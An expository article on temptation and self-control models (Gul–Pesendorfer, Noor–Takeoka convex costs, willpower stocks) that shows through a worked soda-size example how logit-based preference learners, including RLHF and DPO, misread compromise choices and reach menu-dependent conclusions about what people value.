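# How preference learners misread middle-option choices when they assume linear self-control costs

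## Temptation, self-control costs and learning values from choices

People trying to resist something sometimes choose differently depending on what else is on offer. A woman who wants to drink less soda might buy a small cup when the choices are small and medium, but a medium when there is also a large. Adding the large reverses her choice between the other two, even though she doesn't buy it and it gives her no new information about them.

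A preference learner is a statistical or AI system that infers what a person values from choices like these. Recommender systems use them, and so does the usual method for training chatbots on human judgements. The soda drinker may like the medium better and have made a mistake in her first purchase. Or she may have preferred the small both times, but found it too hard to hold out for it once the large was in view. If she likes the medium, a delivery app serves her well by putting it at the top of the screen; if she was struggling, the app would do better to hide the large. Which conclusion a learner reaches depends on its model of how people choose, especially what it assumes about the cost of resisting temptation.

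### The Gul–Pesendorfer model

A menu is the set of options a person can choose from on one occasion. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) assigns two numbers to every option on the menu. Commitment utility, u, is how good the option is by the person's own ranking when no temptation is present. Temptation utility, v, is how strongly the option tempts her at the moment of choice.

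In their example, a person thinking about lunch in the morning, before she is hungry, would rather eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows that by noon she will crave the hamburger. If she can pick her restaurant in advance, she likes best the one that serves only the vegetarian dish, then the one that serves both, and least the one that serves only hamburgers. She prefers "vegetarian only" to "both", so the availability of the hamburger makes her worse off, which would never happen to a person without temptations. She also prefers "both" to "hamburger only", so she must expect to resist the hamburger and order the vegetarian dish. She will eat the same meal at either of her top two restaurants, but she will enjoy the visit less at the one that also serves hamburgers.

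Gul and Pesendorfer put the loss into a formula. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of { u(x) − ( max over y in A of v(y) − v(x) ) }.

The inner bracket is the temptation gap, which is the temptation utility of the menu's most tempting option minus that of the option she picks. The self-control cost is proportional to this gap, so it is zero if she gives in completely. In the formula as it stands, each unit of the gap lowers her utility by one unit. It helps to write that rate separately as κ, so that the self-control cost is κ times the gap. Gul and Pesendorfer do much the same when they multiply v by a constant and hold u fixed. As the constant grows, resisting lowers her utility so much that her choices come closer to following v alone.

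Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a person's ranking of menus follows this formula exactly when the ranking satisfies four axioms. Two are routine (the ranking is complete and transitive, and it has no sudden jumps). The third, Set Betweenness, captures temptation: if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the two menus merged into one must rank between them. It rests on the assumption that an option she does not choose can only hurt her, and that only the most tempting one does. This rules out a dieter who can tolerate having either chocolate or potato chips in the cupboard but finds having both worse than having either one alone. The fourth axiom, Independence, matters most for the soda drinker.

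### One score for every menu

Under a linear cost, the person picks the option x with the highest value of

u(x) − κ(max v − v(x)) = (u(x) + κv(x)) − κ max v.

The last term is the same for every x on the menu, so it does not affect her choice. She picks the option with the highest choice score, w(x) = u(x) + κv(x). *Uphill self-control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2010) describes this score as a compromise between what she thinks she should choose and what tempts her. The most tempting option lowers the value of the whole menu, but it cannot change how she ranks the other options.

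Economists call this kind of consistency the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). Ignoring ties, it means that a person who picks x from a menu containing y never picks y from another menu containing x. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, recall the standard result that choices obey WARP exactly when a single ranking explains all of them. Here, w gives such a ranking.

The soda drinker's choices don't fit the linear model. Her first purchase requires w(small) to exceed w(medium), her second requires the reverse, and no choice of u, v and κ can satisfy both. If her costs were linear, she could only have stayed with the small when the large cup was added or, if the large scored highest, switched to the large.

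Temptation alone does not guarantee consistent choices across menus, as Gul and Pesendorfer point out with a variant of their own model. In this variant, the cost of choosing x is s(x) times the gap between the highest v on the menu and v(x), where s(x) is a susceptibility attached to x. Because s(x) varies with x, the max v term no longer cancels when options are compared. The person still behaves like someone who suffers from temptation, but she may choose only x from one menu and only y from another, even though both menus contain x and y.

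The Independence axiom rules such cases out. It requires that if she prefers menu A to menu B, she also prefers a mixture of A with some third menu C to the same mixture of B with C. Part of the justification is the usual one for choice under risk, that the chance of ending up with C is the same in both mixtures and so should not matter. The other part is that she does not care whether the uncertainty resolves before or after she chooses from the menu. Lipman and Pesendorfer doubt the second part where temptation is involved. Turning down a lottery ticket that might become a dessert is probably easier than turning down a dessert on the table, so the timing could well matter to her. Noor and Takeoka give up Independence for related reasons, and one of their models has convex costs, meaning that the self-control cost rises at an increasing rate as the gap grows.

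### How a preference learner fits values to choices

A preference learner starts with a record of menus and what the person chose from each. It represents each option with an unknown number and uses a rule to turn those numbers into choice probabilities. It then searches for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable.

The rule is nearly always the logit, which also goes by the names softmax and Boltzmann:

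P(x from A) = exp(βw(x)) / Σ over y in A of exp(βw(y)).

Options with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, and β controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she comes to pick the top-scoring option almost every time. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn to maximise a reward. It underlies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a chatbot's answers and a reward model learns to predict their verdicts. With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

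One can derive the logit by supposing that a person adds a random disturbance to each option's score and chooses the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped but lopsided, the choice probabilities match those given above. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives this derivation and notes that an analyst can then estimate the utilities by logistic regression, a routine statistical procedure. That convenience probably explains some of the model's popularity.

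Adding noise does not free the learner from the restriction that WARP imposed. Divide the probability of one option by that of another and the sum in the denominator disappears:

P(x from A) / P(y from A) = exp(β(w(x) − w(y))).

The right-hand side does not depend on the rest of the menu. Suppose customers split 75 to 25 between small and medium cups when those are the only sizes. If a large cup is added and takes 20 percent of sales, the logit model implies that the remaining 80 percent splits in the same ratio, with 60 percent buying the small and 20 percent the medium. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis considers it a virtue when the options are separate, because a designer can add or remove one without recalibrating the others, and a fault when they overlap. For example, if the model is given ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer,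 all equally good, it assigns about 91 percent of the probability to the paraphrases combined.

So a logit learner can reproduce the soda drinker's two purchases only by attributing at least part of the pattern to chance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that using a fixed β in RLHF amounts to assuming that people depart from their true preferences through uniform random noise, with no systematic bias. But the soda drinker's departure is systematic, so she would presumably repeat it next week, and more data would not average it away.

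Many data sets could not show the reversal, because judges in RLHF typically compare two answers at a time and there is no third option to affect their choice. Pitis notes that the independence property holds trivially in this case. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists other things that a learner can't get from pairs, including the mix of tastes in a pool of judges, which it can identify only from rankings of three or more answers. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for a model that drops the independence assumption, and built an efficient estimator for it that uses best-of-three choices. Both works study variety in people's tastes, and neither discusses self-control. But a learner that sees only pairs also can't detect when adding a large cup changes the choice between a small and a medium.

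### What choices alone cannot reveal

Even if a person's self-control costs are linear, her choices reveal w only up to scale, since doubling every score and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Her choices also don't reveal how w divides into u and κv. For any temptation utility v, the commitment utility u = w − κv produces exactly the same behaviour.

Suppose Ana and Ben both have a choice score of 4 for a salad and 6 for a burger. Ana simply likes burgers, so her commitment utilities are also 4 and 6, and neither dish tempts her. Ben's commitment utilities are 4 for the salad and 1 for the burger, but the burger has a temptation value, κv, of 5 and the salad has none. Both order the burger when offered the two dishes, so no number of lunch orders will tell them apart. Yet removing the burger from the menu lowers Ana's utility from 6 to 4 and raises Ben's from 1 to 4. Lipman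 and Pesendorfer describe the same problem with a man who struggles to control his calorie intake. At the table he looks like an ordinary lover of rich food, and only his habit of avoiding menus with rich food reveals the struggle.

That is why Gul and Pesendorfer work with rankings of menus that people make in advance. A menu with a single option involves no temptation, so its value is that option's u. To learn about v, take a pair in which the person expects to resist, such as a salad worth 4 and a burger worth 1 whose pull is only 2. The menu with both is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and the drop from 4 to 2 is the self-control cost, κ times the temptation gap. Ben's drop, from 4 to 1, is less informative because he gives in, so it measures what he forgoes and puts only a lower limit on the burger's pull. Since the options in the theory include lotteries, rankings can reveal the size of such drops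 as well as their direction, much as the gambles a person accepts reveal how strongly she prefers one thing to another. Apart from degenerate cases, a full ranking of menus by someone who exercises self-control fixes u and κv up to a common unit and two arbitrary zero points. It does not separate κ from the scale of v, because the two appear only as a product.

Menu rankings alone also can't distinguish self-control from randomly giving in. In the last example, the menu with both dishes was worth 2 because the person always eats the salad, worth 4, and the effort of resisting subtracts 2. Someone else might never exert self-control but have cravings that vary from day to day, so that he gives in on two days out of three. He gets 4 from the salad a third of the time and 1 from the other dish the rest of the time, which also averages 2. According to a theorem by Eddie Dekel and Lipman, which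 Lipman and Pesendorfer report, a model of random giving-in can match any ranking of menus that the self-control model produces. The two people in the example can be distinguished by what they eat, but choices from a menu aren't enough without menu rankings either.

Few systems observe people ranking menus, so a practical learner needs a substitute, and *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) uses ratings. Its recommender assumes that a viewer picks the item with the highest value of λu + (1 − λ)v, where u is the item's "enrichment", v its temptation, and λ the weight on enrichment. Dividing by λ gives the same choice score as before, with κ = (1 − λ)/λ. After watching, the viewer leaves a rating, which is assumed to combine u and v with more weight on enrichment, on the theory that people reflect more when they rate than when they click. Because choices and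 ratings weight u and v differently, the system can estimate each separately, but the estimates are only as good as that theory. In their test on MovieLens film ratings, Anwar and colleagues assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings at all.

Their recommender is a linear learner, a preference learner whose model of the person has linear self-control costs. They use this assumption in their main proof, where they treat recommending a set of items as equivalent to recommending only the item in it with the highest choice score. The two are equivalent in terms of what a viewer with linear costs chooses, but not for someone like the soda drinker, because an item she never picks can change which of the others she picks.

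### The drink example in numbers

Borah and Garg (2022), in *Reference-dependent self-control*, supply a set of utilities for a drinker of this kind.

| Drink | Commitment utility (u) | Temptation utility (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 13 | 1 |
| Medium | 7 | 3 |
| Large | 2 | 5 |

She judges the small drink best and the large one worst, but the large one tempts her most and the small one least. Her true self-control cost is φ(r) = r², where r is the temptation gap. A gap of 2 lowers her utility by 4 units and a gap of 4 lowers it by 16, whereas under a linear cost the second loss would be only double the first. The learner's only data are what she bought and what else was for sale.

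## How convex costs produce a middle choice

The drinker's cost of r² is one case of the convex model that Noor and Takeoka proposed in 2010. They keep Gul and Pesendorfer's two utilities and change only how the temptation gap turns into a cost. The value of a menu A becomes

U(A) = max over x in A of { u(x) − φ( max over y in A of v(y) − v(x) ) },

where φ(0) = 0 and φ rises at an increasing rate. The person picks the option that gives the maximum. Setting φ(r) = κr brings back the linear model.

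Noor and Takeoka give the example of a dieter who goes without when he can have either no dessert or a small one, but takes the small one when a large dessert is also available. They call this an uphill battle, in which a small departure from temptation is easier than a big one. To go without, he has to turn down a small dessert in the first case but a large one in the second, which may be more than he can manage. Taking the small dessert still lets him resist the large one, with less effort than going without.

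The model requires φ to be convex only up to the largest gap at which the person ever resists. Beyond that gap she always gives in, so the curve's exact shape doesn't affect her choices.

### The drinker's four menus

Three drinks make four menus with at least two options. The table shows each drink's net value on each menu, which is its commitment utility minus the self-control cost of choosing it from that menu.

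| Menu | Small | Medium | Large | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium | 13 − 4 = 9 | 7 − 0 = 7 | – | Small |
| Medium, large | – | 7 − 4 = 3 | 2 − 0 = 2 | Medium |
| Small, large | 13 − 16 = −3 | – | 2 − 0 = 2 | Large |
| Small, medium, large | 13 − 16 = −3 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 2 − 0 = 2 | Medium |

The first and last rows together show a compromise choice because she buys the small when the alternative is the medium, but buys the medium once the large is added. On the first menu, the medium is the most tempting drink, so buying it takes no self-control, while buying the small leaves a gap of 2. Adding the large widens both gaps by 2. This raises the medium's cost from 0 to 4 as its gap grows from 0 to 2, and the small's cost from 4 to 16 as its gap grows from 2 to 4. The small therefore loses 8 more units than the medium, which is enough to reverse its original lead of 2. Under a linear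 cost, both drinks would have lost 2κ, and she would still have chosen the small.

She buys the medium from the full menu only if the large is moderately tempting. When Borah and Garg raise the large's temptation utility from 5 to 6, the net values of the small, medium and large on the full menu become −12, −2 and 2, so she gives in and buys the large. With the other numbers held fixed, she buys the small if the large's temptation utility is below 3.5, the medium if it is between 3.5 and about 5.2, and the large if it is higher.

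Her choices from pairs also form a cycle. She buys the small over the medium, the medium over the large, and the large over the small, which no ranking of the three drinks can produce. She chooses this way because she can resist a drink one size up but not one two sizes up. Resisting the next size costs her 4, which is less than the 6 units of commitment utility she gains by choosing the small over the medium, or the 5 she gains by choosing the medium over the large. Choosing the small over the large would gain her 11 but cost her 16. Borah and Garg point out that people with cyclical choices may be vulnerable to a money pump, in which a trader leads someone through the cycle and collects a small payment at each swap.

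A person can make compromise choices even if her choices from pairs don't form a cycle. Suppose the large had a temptation utility of 4. The drinker would buy the small over the large, with net values of 4 and 2, and her choices from all three pairs would fit the ranking small, medium, large. But from the full menu she would still buy the medium, which would have a net value of 6, against 4 for the small. Someone who saw only her choices from pairs would have no reason to expect this.

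### Why no linear rate selects the medium

We can plot each drink as a point, with temptation utility on the horizontal axis and commitment utility on the vertical axis. The small is at (1, 13), the medium at (3, 7) and the large at (5, 2). For a person with linear costs, options with the same choice score u + κv lie on a straight line that falls by κ for every unit to the right. If we slide a ruler at that slope down from above all the points, the first point it touches is her choice.

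The ruler can touch the middle point first only if that point lies above the line joining its two neighbours. If the point lies exactly on the line, it can at best tie. Here the line from small to large falls 11 units over a distance of 4, so at v = 3 it passes through 7.5. The medium has u = 7, which is half a unit below the line, so the ruler reaches the small or the large first at any tilt.

The medium beats the small only if 7 + 3κ exceeds 13 + κ, which requires κ above 3. It beats the large only if 7 + 3κ exceeds 2 + 5κ, which requires κ below 2.5. No rate satisfies both conditions, so she never buys the medium from the full menu. She buys the small if κ is below 2.75 and the large if it is above 2.75.

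With a convex cost, options with equal net value on the full menu lie on a curve instead of a straight line. The curve's height is a constant plus φ(5 − v), so it is 4 units higher at the medium than at the large, and 16 units higher at the small. A straight line between the curve's two ends would be 8 units higher at the medium than at the large, so the curve is 4 units below that line at the medium. The medium option itself is only half a unit below the line joining the small and large options. As the curve moves down, it therefore touches the medium first, which means the medium has the highest net value.

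If the medium had a commitment utility of 8, it would lie above the line, and a person with a linear cost and κ between 2.5 and 3 would choose it from the full menu. But that person would also choose it when only the small and medium were on sale. So a linear cost can sometimes explain why someone buys a middle option, but never the switch.

The line condition also limits another explanation of the dieter's behaviour. In *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2015) suppose that seeing a large dessert sets off a craving, which raises the cost of resisting each unit of temptation. This cost per unit then differs between menus, so the dieter can switch from no dessert to a small one. But on any one menu, the same rate applies to every option. With the drinker's utilities, a craving could therefore move her from the small to the large, but it could not make her buy the medium from the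 full menu.

### Which axiom goes and which stays

The convex model still satisfies Set Betweenness, so merging two menus produces one that ranks between them. For the drinker, the menu of small and medium is worth 9, the menu of large alone is worth 2, and the menu of all three is worth 3. As in the linear model, a menu's value depends only on the option she chooses and the most tempting one.

Noor and Takeoka keep only two weaker parts of Independence, the axiom about mixing two menus with a third. One part applies to menus with a single option, where there is nothing to resist. The other concerns which options tempt the person away from which others, so it doesn't restrict the cost of resisting them.

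Some experimental results suggest why the full axiom might fail. Takeoka's *Temptation, Certainty Effect, and Diminishing Self-Control* (2007) discusses a study by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in which 82 percent of subjects preferred $100 now to $110 in four weeks. When each payment had only a 50 percent chance, the share choosing the earlier one fell to 39 percent. If the attraction of immediate money is a temptation, a linear cost can't explain the change. Under a linear cost, halving the odds halves both the gain from waiting and the cost of resisting, so anyone who gave in before should still give in.

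With a convex cost, halving the chance of getting the drink reduces the cost of resisting by more than half. When the choice is between the small and the large, the drinker gives in, because resisting would gain her 11 and cost 16. Now suppose that, after she chooses, a coin toss decides whether she gets the drink or nothing. The gain from choosing the small falls to 5.5. The gap falls from 4 to 2, which reduces the cost to 4, so she chooses the small. Under Independence, the coin toss could not change her choice.

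Keren and Roelofsma's result fits this account but doesn't establish it. People may prefer payments that are certain for reasons that have nothing to do with self-control, and Takeoka mentions another model that explains the same data through inconsistent preferences over time. Noor and Takeoka say that it will take more experiments to show that convex costs produce such choices.

The convex-cost model reduces to the linear one exactly when a condition called self-control linearity holds. The condition concerns two menus, each with an option the person would choose and a more tempting one that she would resist. A third menu offers two lotteries, one a coin toss between the two options she would choose and the other a coin toss between the two tempting ones. Self-control linearity requires the third menu to be worth exactly the average of the first two.

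Suppose the gaps on the original menus are 1 and 3, which cost the drinker 1 and 9 units, an average of 5. The gap between the lotteries is 2, which costs her 4 units. She therefore values the new menu at one unit more than the average value of the original menus, and the condition fails. With a linear cost, the gap of 2 costs 2κ, which equals the average of κ and 3κ. A person in the convex model has linear costs if and only if the cost of the new menu equals the average cost of the original menus in every such comparison.

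### Why costs might be convex

The main psychological argument for convex costs comes from the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Their *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) models a person as a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which cares only about the present. The long-run self can change what the current short-run self wants, but only by lowering the utility of both. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the outcome is the same as if a single person maximised her long-term utility minus a self-control cost. The cost depends on the best immediate utility available and the immediate utility of what she chooses, and it may be linear or convex.

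One argument for a convex cost starts from an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin. Subjects memorised a number with either two or seven digits, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the real desserts were in front of them, 63 percent of those with the long number chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those with the short one. When they saw only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

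Fudenberg and Levine infer that remembering the long number used up mental resources that subjects needed to resist the cake. They argue that if using up these resources makes further resistance more costly, then resistance itself should too, because it draws on the same resources. A more tempting dessert would therefore raise the cost of further resistance, as a longer number would.

The experiment doesn't test this last step because, as Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge, a linear cost whose rate depends on the length of the number fits the data equally well. The two versions make different predictions when a third option is added, but Shiv and Fedorikhin offered just two. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate the difference with a person with convex costs who chooses broccoli over frozen yogurt but takes the yogurt if ice cream is also available. If her costs were linear, the temptation of the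 ice cream would be a "sunk cost", and she would still choose the broccoli. An experiment with two desserts could also distinguish the versions if subjects had only a small chance of receiving the one they picked. More of them would then choose fruit if the cost were convex, for the same reason that the coin toss helped the drinker, but their choices wouldn't change if it were linear.

In a later paper, *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* (2011), Fudenberg and Levine give further reasons for convexity and apply it to other puzzles. They cite the psychologist Roy Baumeister and others, who describe self-control as a limited resource, perhaps measurable by blood glucose. They add that people often reward themselves in one part of life, such as food, when exerting self-control in another, such as work. With a convex cost and a short-run self that looks one day ahead, their model fits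 most of the data they consider on attitudes to risk. This is only indirect support for convex costs, because the model also relies on assumptions about saving and spending, and its fit to the data on mental load is very sensitive to the exact parameter values.

Psychologists now dispute the limited-resource theory. Its best-known prediction, ego depletion, is that people do worse on a task requiring self-control if they have just done another. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recount that their meta-analysis of published studies found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Another team's analysis found signs of bias in the smaller studies, and its corrected estimate was close to zero. Then 23 laboratories tested the effect on 2,141 people and did not find it.

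Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the project's first task may not have been tiring enough. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every letter e in a text and then had to override the habit. The laboratories kept the complicated crossing-out rules but left out the habit-forming stage. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports that Many Labs 3, another project, also failed to find the effect. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, write that a later test at several sites did not settle the matter either.

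This undermines one argument for convex costs, but the drinker's choices don't depend on ego depletion. Depletion concerns how using self-control affects a person's self-control later. A compromise choice requires only that, within a single decision, the second half of a gap is harder to resist than the first. This could be true even if an hour of crossing out letters had no effect on people's self-control afterwards.

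Depletion does become relevant when a convex model covers a stretch of time. Resisting a gap of 4 once has a cost of 16 for the drinker, but resisting a gap of 2 twice has a total cost of only 8. Dividing the same evening into more periods can therefore lower the modeled cost of resistance, even though nothing about the evening has changed. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) combines convex costs with short periods by making the cost depend on how much self-control the person has used recently, so that version does depend on something like depletion being real.

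### A fixed stock of willpower

Resistance might also have a hard limit. In *Willpower and compromise effect*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2020) assume that a person has a stock of willpower, w, and can choose an option only if its temptation gap is no larger than w. She picks the one with the highest commitment utility among these options.

In their example, a customer collecting a rental car prefers an economy car to a mid-size one and a mid-size one to a luxury one, but the cars' temptation utilities are 0, 2 and 4 respectively. With a willpower stock of 5, he takes the economy car whatever else is on offer. With a stock of 1, he always takes the most tempting car available. With a stock of 3, he takes the economy car if the only alternative is the mid-size, because the gap in temptation between them is 2. If the luxury car is also available, the gap between the economy car and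 the most tempting option rises to 4, which exceeds his stock, so he takes the mid-size.

This is a limiting case of convex costs, in which φ is zero for gaps up to w and infinite beyond. The person can resist at no cost until their willpower runs out, and then cannot resist at all. Like the drinker's r², this function makes the second half of a gap of 4 harder to resist than the first, but the difference is more extreme.

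Borah and Garg work out the drinker's choices from pairs for a willpower stock of 3. She can resist a gap of 2, so she buys the small over the medium and the medium over the large. She can't resist a gap of 4, so she buys the large over the small. On the full menu, she again can't choose the small because its gap is 4, but the medium's gap is only 2, so she buys the medium, which she prefers to the large. All four purchases are the same as before, and any stock of at least 2 but less than 4 gives the same result, so we can't tell from these purchases whether her costs rise gradually or hit a limit. In both models, as Borah and Garg show, adding a healthier drink never leads her to switch to a healthier one among those already on sale.

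It takes at least four options to tell the two models apart by choices alone. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example with commitment utilities of 5.5, 2.5, 1 and 0, and temptation utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 2.5. A person whose cost is r² chooses the second option over the fourth, since their net values are 0.25 and 0. But when all four are available, she chooses the third, with a net value of 0.75, because it takes much less effort than the second. A fixed stock of willpower can't produce this pattern. The fourth option is the most tempting in both cases, so choosing the second takes the same willpower in each. If she can choose the second over the fourth, she can also choose it when all four are available, and she would not choose the third, which she likes less.

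For any finite set of options, some convex cost function can reproduce every choice that a fixed stock of willpower would produce. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore warn that an analyst who sees choices from only a few options could attribute them to the wrong model.

The difference affects the drinker's welfare even when it doesn't affect what she buys. When she buys the small from the menu of small and medium, a self-control cost of r² reduces her net value to 9. With a willpower stock of 3, resisting the medium has no self-control cost, so she gets the full 13. Removing the medium would make her 4 units better off in the first case and no better off in the second, even though she buys the small in every case.

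## What the linear learner infers about values

No linear learner can reproduce all four of the drinker's purchases, and what it gets wrong depends on the rest of its data. Borah and Garg give her utilities and work out some of her choices, but they don't fit a learner to them. The calculations below are new and treat those utilities as true.

### When only the rate is unknown

Suppose the learner already has her true commitment and temptation utilities, perhaps from a long questionnaire, and needs to estimate only the rate κ. Economists do something similar when they fit Gul and Pesendorfer's model to household spending. In *Estimating Temptation and Commitment Over the Life-Cycle*, Kovacs, Low and Moran (2020) assume that a household is most tempted to spend all its available money at once. Temptation utility in their model is λ times the ordinary utility of consumption, and the self-control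 cost is linear, so λ corresponds to κ. They estimate λ at 22 percent from US data, compared with 5 and 19 percent in two earlier studies.

This approach fails for the drinker once she buys the medium from the full menu, because no κ gives the medium the highest choice score. To account for the purchase, the learner must change at least one of its initial utilities.

Write û for the learner's estimate of u, and keep the true temptation utilities of 1, 3 and 5. The medium has the top score, or ties for it, when

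û(S) − û(M) ≤ 2κ ≤ û(M) − û(L).

So whatever κ is, the small option's lead over the medium can't exceed the medium's lead over the large. Her true leads are 6 and 5, which break this limit. To make the leads equal, the learner could lower the small or the large by a full unit, or raise the medium by half a unit. The smaller change is enough for the medium because raising it shrinks the first lead and widens the second.

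The remaining examples use a learner called the choice-fitted learner, which has κ = 2.7 and estimated commitment utilities of 13 for the small, 8 for the medium and 2 for the large. Its choice scores are 15.7, 16.1 and 15.5 respectively, so it correctly predicts that the drinker will choose the medium from the full menu. But its estimated utility for the medium is one unit higher than the drinker's actual utility.

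The extra unit makes up for a self-control cost that the learner has underestimated. On the full menu, her self-control cost is actually 12 units higher for the small than for the medium. With κ at 2.7 per unit of temptation, the learner estimates a difference of only 5.4, which is not enough to offset the small's true lead of 6. It can't raise κ enough to offset that lead, because it would then predict that she gives in and buys the large. So it reduces its estimate of the small's lead to 5.

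An error of one unit leaves her ranking of the drinks intact, but the error can be larger. If she valued the small at 18 instead of 13, she would still buy the medium from the full menu, since the medium's net value would be 3 and the small's 2. The learner would then have to raise the medium's value from 7 to at least 10 if it kept the other two values fixed.

A learner that treats its commitment utilities as more reliable than its temptation utilities could adjust the temptation utilities. Raising the medium's temptation utility from 3 to about 3.2 is enough. The learner would then infer that she finds the medium slightly more tempting than she does, and would still fail to capture how hard it is for her to choose the small. Her purchases can't show which adjustment is better, because they depend only on the sum u + κv.

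Kovacs and colleagues report a cruder case of the same problem. They estimate the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily households shift spending between periods when the return on saving changes. The estimate is 1.2 when the model includes temptation but 0.6 when it doesn't, because the remaining parameters then have to account for temptation's effects. They assume a linear self-control cost, so they don't show how much ignoring curvature in that cost would matter.

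### Learning from purchases alone

A shop's recommender would usually know neither set of utilities, so it would have to fit a single score to each drink. Suppose a logit learner does this with equal numbers of purchases from each of the four menus. Let a, m and l be the exponentials of the scores for the small, medium and large, with β absorbed into the scores. The probability of one purchase from each menu is then

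a/(a + m) × m/(m + l) × l/(a + l) × m/(a + m + l).

Swapping a and l leaves this product unchanged, and the best fit is unique up to scale, so the small and the large must have equal scores. Setting a = l = 1 reduces the product to

m² / [2(1 + m)²(2 + m)],

which is largest when m² − m − 4 = 0. The solution is m = (1 + √17)/2, or about 2.56, so the medium's score exceeds the other two by ln 2.56, about 0.94. The table shows what the learner predicts.

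| Menu | Small | Medium | Large | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium | 28% | 72% | – | Small |
| Medium, large | – | 72% | 28% | Medium |
| Small, large | 50% | – | 50% | Large |
| Small, medium, large | 22% | 56% | 22% | Medium |

She ranks the small drink best and the large worst, but if we interpret these scores as her values, she likes the medium best and is indifferent between the small and the large. When only the small and medium are on sale, the learner predicts a 72 percent chance that she buys the medium, though she never buys it from that menu.

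The columns of predicted purchases add up to one small, two mediums and one large, exactly what she bought. A logit fit with a separate score for each option always matches these totals, and the scores depend only on the totals and on which menus were offered. With the same menus and totals, the fit would be the same if she had bought the small when the large was present rather than when it was absent.

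The fit is also very poor. The fitted scores give her four purchases a joint probability of 5.7 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for picking at random from each menu. If the purchases had followed a single ranking, the learner could have predicted each one with near certainty by moving the scores far enough apart. Here, raising any one score makes some purchases more likely and others less likely, so the best fit keeps the scores close together. The learner therefore predicts that the drinker's choices will vary a great deal from one occasion to the next, although she always buys the same thing from the same menu.

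A designer could relax the assumptions behind the logit, but the formulas would then become much more complicated, according to the statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024).

### How the mix of menus affects the answer

The figure of 72 percent assumes that the full menu appears as often as each pair. Now let the full menu appear k times for every round of the three pairs. The equation for m becomes

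m² − (2k − 1)m − 2(k + 1) = 0,

and the prediction for the small and medium menu changes with k.

| Full menus per round of pairs | Predicted chance of medium over small |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 95% |

The drinker behaves the same way in every row, and she always buys the small from this menu. With no full menus, she chooses each drink in exactly one of its two pairings, so the learner treats her as indifferent among all three. Each additional full menu adds a purchase of the medium.

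Other mixes of menus lead the learner to infer that she prefers the small. If the small and medium menu appears five times as often as each of the others, the learner predicts that she will choose the small over the medium 74 percent of the time. A shop using this learner could therefore conclude that she prefers either drink, depending on how often it runs out of large cups.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version of this result for data consisting only of pairs. They consider the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit for two options. Fitting it makes the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the true ones on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. These weights don't affect what the learner converges on if the model is right, because one set of scores then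 fits every pair. But if the model is wrong, a better fit for one pair can mean a worse fit for another, and the common pairs influence the result more.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which this reverses a preference. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of its answers, without a separate reward model. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the language model has only one adjustable parameter. Near its starting point, it can represent only rewards of the form α, −α and 0, respectively. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, training makes α positive, which ranks that pair correctly. But the second answer, which has the highest true reward, then gets the lowest fitted reward.

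If most comparisons were between the first and second answers, α would be negative. The second answer would correctly rank highest, but the first would wrongly rank below the third. In this example, the people comparing the answers obey the Bradley–Terry model and have no trouble with self-control. The language model goes wrong because it has too few parameters. The drinker's learner has a similar problem, because it also has to fit several comparisons with a model that can't fit them all.

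The mix also changes if a shop adds a near-copy of something it already sells. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding such copies can significantly change the rewards estimated by regularised maximum likelihood, a standard method of estimating rewards from human comparisons. The drinker's purchases show that this can happen even without regularisation. Suppose the shop sells the large in two nearly identical cups and offers its drinks only in pairs, each equally often. With one large cup, all three drinks had the same score. With two, she chooses the medium in two of its three pairings and the small in only one of its three. The learner now predicts that she will choose the medium over the small 74 percent of the time.

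A shop's menus are rarely a random sample, either. A delivery app might show more sizes to customers who have bought larger drinks before, so the menus each customer sees would depend on the tastes it is meant to infer. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) analyses data in which both menus and preferences vary with the person choosing. It finds the problem especially serious for models that let an option's utility depend on the menu, as a model of the drinker's choices might. Such models make biased predictions when later menus come from a different source. A more flexible model of the drinker would therefore still need data in which the menus don't depend on who is choosing.

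### Why more data does not help

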